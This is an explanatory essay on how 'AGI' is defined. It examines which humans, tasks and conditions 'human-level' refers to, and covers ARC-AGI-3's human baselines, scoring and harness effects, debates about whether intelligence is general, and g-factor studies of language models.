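In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. That is a strange definition, since very few people have ever done it, but one could at least check whether an AI meets it. Roytburg notes that the September post didn't mention it. Asked whether Astra could build such a company, the analyst Gil Luria said it could in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until someone sees it happen.

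## "Human-level": which humans, which tasks, which conditions

Most definitions of AGI require an AI that is "human-level" or better, but this standard is indefinite until someone specifies at least which people, which tasks, and which conditions. For example, a pocket calculator is far above human level at long division if the human has a pencil, but about level if the human also has a calculator.

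Even within a single paper, "human-level" can refer to different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026) tests AI systems on visual games and puzzles and compares them with people on three benchmarks. One comparison uses members of the public who visited a testing centre. Another uses the median score of 106 people found online. The third uses 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who got 95 percent of the mazes right.

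Definitions also differ in how capable the humans used for comparison must be. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Gary Marcus's 2022 definition requires only resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence.

### Workers, skilled adults and well-educated adults

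The definition in OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The tasks are paid work, and the condition is autonomy, which Business Standard takes to mean that the system should work without a human directing every action. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in each job, the best one, or an average member of the public, who couldn't do skilled jobs such as surgery. "Most" is also vague, because it could be measured by the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. If automation made some kind of work almost free, that work would soon make up a smaller share of the economy. A system that outperforms people at most of today's economically valuable work might therefore not outperform them at most of next decade's.

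An older proposal is clearer about how good the machine has to be. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). By this standard, a machine has to be good enough for the job, which is often how employers judge people, but it doesn't have to outperform anyone.

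*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines the human comparison group more carefully, grading systems against skilled adults. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, the next level starts at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain that a Competent AGI must reach the median on most tasks, and that AI systems of around 2024 counted only as "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

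Comparing a program with skilled adults can give a very different result from comparing it with all adults. Most adults can't read Finnish, so a program that knew fifty Finnish words would beat the median adult at reading it, but would come last among people who do read Finnish.

Morris and colleagues want tasks with real-world value, which can be social or artistic as well as economic. They focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they don't require physical abilities but think these make a system more general.

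Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as their standard. Their tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score, which is a simple sum. Domains are divided further. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 percent each.

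In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 percent and GPT-4 a score of 27 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning, and zero for storing long-term memories. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only those two models, though much stronger ones had appeared.

Some of the most impressive things AI has done since would not raise the score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model would get nothing extra for proving a famous theorem. Learning new things and still remembering them days later could be worth up to 10 percent.

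Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They test abilities that well-educated people often have, leave out specialised know-how, and say the score doesn't directly predict automation. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not theirs, or the reverse. An AI that kept no memory from one day to the next might still outperform people at much paid work, if someone divided the work into short pieces. An AI that scored 100 percent might lack the specialised know-how for any trade.

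### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The humans, tasks and conditions behind "human-level" are easier to examine in a test whose makers have published the details. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, where the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a player has to find out what things do by trying them. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet thinks of intelligence as efficient learning, and the foundation follows him in defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

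ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They played for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458, but the technical report gives it as 486.

The way the games were chosen guaranteed the study's headline result, that humans can solve 100 percent of them. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, had solved it. The finished benchmark has 135 games.

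The figures for single games are more informative. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but 12 of the 14 who tried bp35 failed. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. In 15 of those games, fewer than half the players finished. ARC Prize also intends the public games to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

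"Humans can solve 100 percent" is true of humans as a group but not of a typical person, just as "humans can run 100 metres in under ten seconds" is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games under the benchmark's own scoring.

Earlier versions of ARC-AGI had a similar problem. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the 98 percent human score listed for the first version came from one person who attempted all 100 tasks. The 100 percent listed for the second version was not any one person's score, and the post puts the average human score at about 53 percent.

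But 42 percent is not the true level of human ability at these games either. The same post points out that people with a fixed 90 minutes and a bonus for each solution earn the most by giving up quickly on hard problems. The post was about ARC-AGI-2, but ARC-AGI-3 had a similar arrangement, and its timings are consistent with this strategy. Half of the failed attempts that ended within 20 minutes had lasted less than five. ARC Prize excluded a few participants who had rushed from game to game, but people with more time and a bigger bonus would probably have solved more.

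The choice of tasks also favours people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI" by design. This is a sensible way to look for what AI still lacks, but it doesn't measure how AI compares with people overall, just as a mental arithmetic contest wouldn't, because it would favour machines.

### The second-best player and the median player

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't just record whether a player finishes a level. It counts moves, and compares an AI's count with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$, then

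$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline's moves to the AI's to penalize systems that try things blindly until something works. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first. The score for a game is capped at 100 percent.

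The score depends on whose move count is used as $h$. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 10 moves and the median person in 20. An AI that takes 20 moves scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25 percent, against the second-best person and $(20/20)^2$, or 100 percent, against the median person.

ARC-AGI-3 first used the second-best of ten first-time players as its human baseline, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player after finding at least one level where players had to guess early on and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. With a baseline close to the best human run, a wrong guess led to a low score. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent performance.

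These changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores. But the best of the leading models had scored 0.37 percent in March, and an AI that finishes hardly any levels gains little from an easier baseline, though the choice of baseline matters far more once it can finish them.

The median also includes only people who finished the level, so someone who got stuck doesn't lower the standard. In bp35, only two of 14 people finished the last level, so the human standard there comes from those two.

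momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for arranging an analysis so that it gives the desired result. The complaint is that ARC Prize set the human score at 100 percent by definition and then punished anything below it. This is right about the headline, which compares a group's completion rate with each model's squared efficiency. The further complaint that the metric is close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans has aged less well. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appears in July with 30 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September with 72.

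### What the model may remember

An AI system also needs a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

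According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. The standard set-up does make comparisons between models fairer, but it's less obviously fair for comparing models with people, who could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

ARC Prize had another reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game and zero on another. Without it, the model scored zero on both. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. That seems correct when the harness contains strategies for particular games. But keeping a model's earlier reasoning doesn't give it a strategy, so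 the Duke result is a weak argument against doing that.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to write. A second one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserved its private reasoning between requests and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games, at different settings for how much the model reasons:

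| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (US dollars) | Adapter cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,791 | 23,457 |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this gap. It also emphasizes a widely shared launch comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which were achieved with different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, sets the two numbers side by side and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still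 an enormous gain for two months.

ARC Prize now labels its results by harness because the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to handle. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. By late November, the results list had GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, without giving the harness.

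### Efficient with what?

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, needing far more exploration even when it solved a game. Instead, it found that once leading models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

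Only moves that can change the state of the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

The result is different when the comparison is by cost. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. For its own comparison, ARC Prize paid human players $115 per session, and they tried about nine games each, so an attempt cost $12.78 before bonuses. Astra was roughly 27 times as expensive per game, but this somewhat overstates the difference because the people often failed. If they succeed 42 percent of the time, as on the public games, a human solution costs about $35 with the bonus, and Astra's costs about ten times that.

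ARC Prize suggests that energy would be a closer comparison, since most of the fee pays for a person's time and willingness to turn up. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at ordinary electricity prices, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. People very probably use far less energy than Astra, but ARC Prize gives no figure for Astra's electricity use, and it can't be worked out from the price of a run, which also covers chips, buildings and profit. Neither comparison counts a person's childhood and schooling or a model's expensive training run.

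Efficiency can be measured in moves or in money, depending on the purpose. ARC Prize can count moves because it wants to know how much experience a player needs before it understands something new. A company deciding whom to pay would compare costs.

Despite the score, ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and closed. Their rules are fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. The real world is more complicated and open-ended. The warning fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to learn *any* skill a human can. A system that mastered these games would have shown that it can learn one kind of thing, though failing at them would be enough to show that it doesn't meet the definition.

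### Who fills in the blanks

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can choose which humans, tasks and conditions define "human-level" without deciding what is worth doing. They start from the idea that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good in some way, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour to value.

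They find such decisions in all the main definitions. OpenAI's charter counts only paid work, which leaves out looking after your own children. Morris and colleagues reject a purely economic standard but leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Facts about machines can't settle whether making coffee should count for more than writing an essay.

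Choosing which people to compare a system with raises the same issue. Most definitions use an individual, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. They think everyone has to rely on values here, so they don't consider it a flaw. They object to people presenting these choices as technical, and to a few large companies making them for everybody.

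One could respond that a standard can simply be a common language. Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the ones engineers use for self-driving cars, and someone could use either scale without believing that it captures the one true meaning of the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best common language depends on its purpose. A scale for tracking progress may be poor at tracking danger, and a scale for danger requires a view about which dangers matter most. Standards also tend to persist, and once institutions have organised themselves around one, as universities have around rankings, people stop noticing that anyone chose it.

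This argument is convincing about the choice of a standard, but it doesn't make the results matters of opinion. When ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median one, it changed what a score of 100 percent meant, but everyone's move counts stayed the same.

A human standard is still reasonable when the question is about human work, as it often is. The purpose of the comparison then largely determines which humans, tasks and conditions to use. A hospital deciding whether an AI should read its X-rays has to compare the AI with the radiologists it could otherwise employ, on the sort of X-rays it gets, with the time and equipment they would have. Comparing the AI with a well-educated adult would be irrelevant, because such a person can't read X-rays. The hospital also has to decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm, a value judgment it already had to make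 about its human staff.

The evidence about Astra falls short by this standard, even though OpenAI's definition of AGI is about work. Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. OpenAI's tables compare these scores with those of other models, not office workers, so they don't show whether a person would do better or worse than 41.4 percent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, states that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

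The reply also applies only to questions about human work. Someone who wants to know how intelligent an octopus is isn't asking whether it could do a human job, so they have no particular reason to compare it with radiologists, well-educated adults or any other group of humans.

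## "General": breadth of ability and a single scale of ability

The word "general" in "general intelligence" has two meanings. In AI it usually means breadth, the ability to do many kinds of task. Psychologists use it for a single underlying quantity that raises or lowers performance on many tasks together. Either can exist without the other. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, but sharpening its blade does not improve its corkscrew. A drop in voltage dims all the lamps in a house, but they only give light.

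### Whether humans are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His main example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to search many possible sequences of moves. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he adds that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess.

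Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can.

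LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say that even if they were, finite memory, time and attention would limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

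The Turing machine argument is weak because an old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. With enough memory and time, it could run any program, including one that would make it intelligent, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. A system's generality must depend on what it can do or learn with the resources it has.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. That may be so, but the argument concerns how well people play chess, not how many things they can do. Carlsen can also cook dinner and learn Spanish, while the program that beats him can only play chess. People usually have this contrast in mind when they call humans general.

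Hassabis made a better point about chess when he said it was amazing that people invented it at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but designing an airliner was not one of those tasks. One could reply that it draws on evolved abilities such as planning and making tools, but then those abilities cover a very wide range of tasks.

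LeCun et al. rightly point out a risk of circular reasoning. If people choose the tasks by thinking of what people do, humans will naturally seem able to do nearly all of them. A list based on what bats do might include many echolocation tasks.

### No free lunch

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument based on the no-free-lunch theorems. These show that if every logically possible problem is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't yet seen.

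Suppose a box has two switches and a light. There are four ways to set the switches, and for each of them the light is either on or off, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways the box could work. If you see that the light is off when both switches are down and on when just one is up, two of the 16 possibilities remain, one with the light on when both switches are up and one with it off. If all 16 were equally likely to begin with, any method of guessing between these two will be right half the time, however intelligent the learner is.

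If the switches are at the top and bottom of a staircase, though, the better guess is "off", because electricians usually wire stairs so that either switch reverses the light. Here it helps to know which boxes are common.

The number of possible problems also grows extremely fast. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^n$ possible combinations of inputs, and a rule has to answer yes or no to each of them, so the number of possible rules is

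$$2^{2^n}$$

There are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules for sorting combinations of $n$ yes-or-no inputs into two groups. That is 16 rules for two inputs, 256 for three, about 4.3 billion for five and about $10^{308}$ for ten. A system with $b$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^b$ states, so it needs at least $2^n$ bits to be able to learn all of these rules. For ten inputs that is only 1,024 bits. But a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 inputs, and $2^{400}$ is about $10^{120}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could learn every possible way of sorting such pictures into two groups.

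Nearly all possible ways of sorting pictures into two groups have no pattern, so it's hard to see why anyone would want a learner to handle them all. They would put a picture in one group and the same picture with one pixel changed in the other, for no reason. The ways of sorting people care about, such as separating pictures that show a 7 from pictures that don't, have regularities that a learner can use. Treating all ways of sorting as equally likely amounts to assuming that what you have seen is no guide to what you haven't, which would make learning impossible.

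So LeCun is right that no intelligence can be completely general, but Hassabis hadn't said one could, and an ability can be general without covering everything. The theorems don't show how much of the useful, patterned part of the space humans can handle. To show that people have important blind spots, one needs examples of problems that have a pattern but that people are bad at. Even one such example supports LeCun's view of humans better than any number of patternless rules. Predicting the shape of a protein is one example. The shape follows from the protein's chemical sequence and is very useful to know, but people were poor at predicting it until Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a specialised AI system.

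### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. An AI has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

They expect specialised systems to get there first, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks will do each of them less well. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they don't think such a system should also fold laundry. They concede that learning related tasks together can help, and this may be a large exception. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models trained simply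 to predict text from the web overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", but their own goal is very broad. A single system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would be general by most people's standards, and broader than many definitions of AGI require. The goal is less demanding if a collection of specialists can meet it together, but then someone has to decide which specialist to use for a new problem, and that seems to take some general ability. The paper also leaves open what makes a task useful, which matters because it determines which of the tasks beyond human ability count.

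### General with respect to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this difficulty into a theorem. He defines AGI by a list of requirements, such as succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones quickly and coping with small changes. All of them depend on a distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks with a weight for how often each comes up. They also depend on a budget of time, memory and so on. Leaving the budget aside, the average performance of a system $A$ is

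$$G_\mu(A) = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\,\Pi(\tau, A)$$

where $\mu(\tau)$ is the weight of task $\tau$ and $\Pi(\tau, A)$ is how well $A$ does at it.

The theorem states that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses a task the system does well and a task it does badly, with the pass mark set between its scores on the two. The system passes if the first task has all the weight and fails if the second does.

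Ordinary distributions can matter as much as those extreme ones. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.1 on physical ones, while system B scores 0.6 on both. If written tasks have a weight of $w$, A averages $0.1 + 0.8w$ and B averages 0.6, so A has the higher average only if written tasks make up more than 62.5 percent of the total. Two people who agree about every score could therefore still disagree about which system is more capable, because they weight the tasks differently.

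Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's status as an AGI, but this is true only of a system that barely qualifies. If the definition allows a system to fail 5 percent of tasks, one that currently fails 1 percent would keep its status until about 4 percent of the weight moved onto tasks it fails.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If A did at least as well as B on every task, it would score at least as high overall under any weights. The weights would also matter much less if abilities were correlated, so that the system that was best at one task was usually best at the others. Psychologists have been measuring how closely people's abilities are correlated for more than a century.

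### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. He suggested that a single factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained this pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

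One way to measure such a factor is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are $K$ tests and each pair has the same correlation $r$, the share of the differences (strictly, of the variance) that it captures is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first principal component explains 10 percent of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, and 55 percent if the tests all correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis, a similar method that leaves out variation specific to each test, typically gives 40 to 50 percent for people.

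Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this statistical pattern from the further claim that a single thing in the brain causes it. There are at least two ways a *g* factor could arise without any one quantity behind it. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests. Or abilities may help each other grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier. Han van der Maas, who compared IQ scores to the Dow Jones average, proposed an explanation of this second kind.

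A *g* factor also doesn't measure how much anyone can do. It describes differences within a group, so the correlations would stay the same if everyone's scores went up by 20 points. Researchers have found similar factors in dogs and orangutans, even though these animals can't do many things people can, such as algebra. This is why Ilić and Gignac object to using "general intelligence" for a high level of ability, as people do when they talk about AGI.

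### A common factor in language models

Several researchers have since repeated the analysis on language models, using AI benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 recent configurations with complete scores, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Krakauer collected scores for 39 major releases, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks.

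| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance captured by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all are higher than the usual figure for people. Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half the variance, from a more varied set of 39 benchmarks with many missing scores it had to estimate. It also found that model rankings correlate nearly as strongly between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding (median 0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

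Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method, explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model gets a higher number for doing well on harder benchmarks. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' results link the tests they did take.

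A single score doesn't capture all the differences between models' abilities, though. Epoch AI found a second, weaker component that a colleague recognised as "Claude". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were unusually good at working as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, and less good at vision and advanced maths. Zhu found only one factor by the usual statistical rule, but three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, although this reversed with a different type of prediction method. Zhu mentions two other studies, one that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number of factors depends partly on the rule for when to stop counting.

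### Why the factor is so large

In a primary school, children with bigger feet are better at spelling because they are older and have had more lessons. Language models have a similar problem, because newer ones tend to beat older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his data, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share fell by about 15 percentage points. Release dates therefore explain part of the pattern, but a lot of it remains.

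Shared training could explain much of the rest. Language models learn from largely the same internet text, by the same method of predicting what comes next. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this shared objective may dominate performance across very different benchmarks. The benchmarks are also mostly in words, and often cover school subjects and programming problems that are common in the training data, so a model that has learned more from that data should do better on all of them. This would be a real common cause, but perhaps a narrower one than general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether they have measured intelligence or something closer to achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

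Companies also know which benchmarks people watch, and they work to raise their scores on all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't also make its models exceptional at maths.

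Experiments might settle this, though more correlations won't. If developers trained a model further on chemistry alone and it also got better at law, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general trend. But outsiders rarely know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

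Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the test-takers share. Legs are essential for running, but the number of legs explains almost none of the differences between runners, because nearly all of them have two. The ADeLe Team, who developed a method for profiling AI systems, point out that an ability won't show up as a factor if every model in a generation has it or every one lacks it. They instead choose 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences, and rate how much of each a question requires. They then compare a model's profile with the requirements of a new question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. People still choose the 18 abilities, but that choice can be judged by how accurate the predictions are.

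### Strange intelligence

A single scale can work tolerably for comparing language models with each other and still fail when the comparison includes people. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is far better than ordinary people at maths but did worse than they did at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. To account for both results, a single number would have to rank Sol both above and below ordinary people. Sol's poor result in the games was partly due to the harness, but the same conflict arises whenever each group does better than the other at something.

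Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the problem of measuring intelligence on a single scale will keep arising. They describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are enormous numbers of both, and no correct way to sort and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula gives a very different result.

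On one account, human intelligence is "familiar" and AI is "strange". Familiarity here means similarity to us, and it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. A system can be familiar outwardly, in how it behaves, or inwardly, in how it works. Strange intelligence combines abilities and failings that rarely go together in people, but it isn't a lower kind of intelligence.

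A bizarre mistake doesn't necessarily show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition system will confidently mislabel it. Critics have taken this to show that such systems never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the systems were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Humans also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

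Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information *to the extent that* abilities are weakly correlated, so their case depends on how strong the correlations are. Among language models they are strong, so an index like Epoch AI's loses much less than one might expect from their argument. A system could also be more capable than humans by being better at everything, which requires no single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely while AI systems are built so differently from us, but that is a prediction about AI and doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

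Strange mistakes can also matter a great deal in practice. A driver who occasionally fails to see a lorry is a bad driver, even if the cause is unusual.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and holds that there are several intelligences that conflict with each other. Her best-known example is the conflict between exploring, or trying things out to see how they work, and exploiting, or using what you already know to get something done. Young children are good at exploring, while adults are better at exploiting. Someone finding out what noises a piano can make isn't practising for a concert at the same time. If Gopnik is right, nobody can be as good as possible at both at the same moment. But people can do one and then the other, and a company can run one copy of a model to explore and another to exploit.

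Krakauer reports apparent statistical evidence of such conflicts in language models. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark must then be below zero on another, and with five benchmarks this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The average therefore isn't evidence that models give up one ability to get another, though which pairs are negative may still be informative.

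### What "uneven" means

People often describe current AI as uneven or "jagged", and GPT-6 Astra is a good example. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult maths problems), 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (which involves operating a computer) and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

These percentages don't show by themselves that Astra is better at maths than at automation. A score depends on how hard the questions are, and leaving out the hard ones could have raised Astra's AutomationBench score to 90 percent. The list looks uneven because most people would find the maths far harder than the office work. Humans would look very uneven too if judged by what is easy for machines. They can cross a crowded room while holding a conversation, but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in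 their heads.

So "uneven" often just means "ordered differently from human ability". But a system can also be uneven in ways that don't depend on a human ranking of difficulty. It would be uneven by any standard if it solved a problem but failed at a simpler problem that is one of the steps, or if it answered a question correctly and then got it wrong after a rewording that doesn't change the answer.

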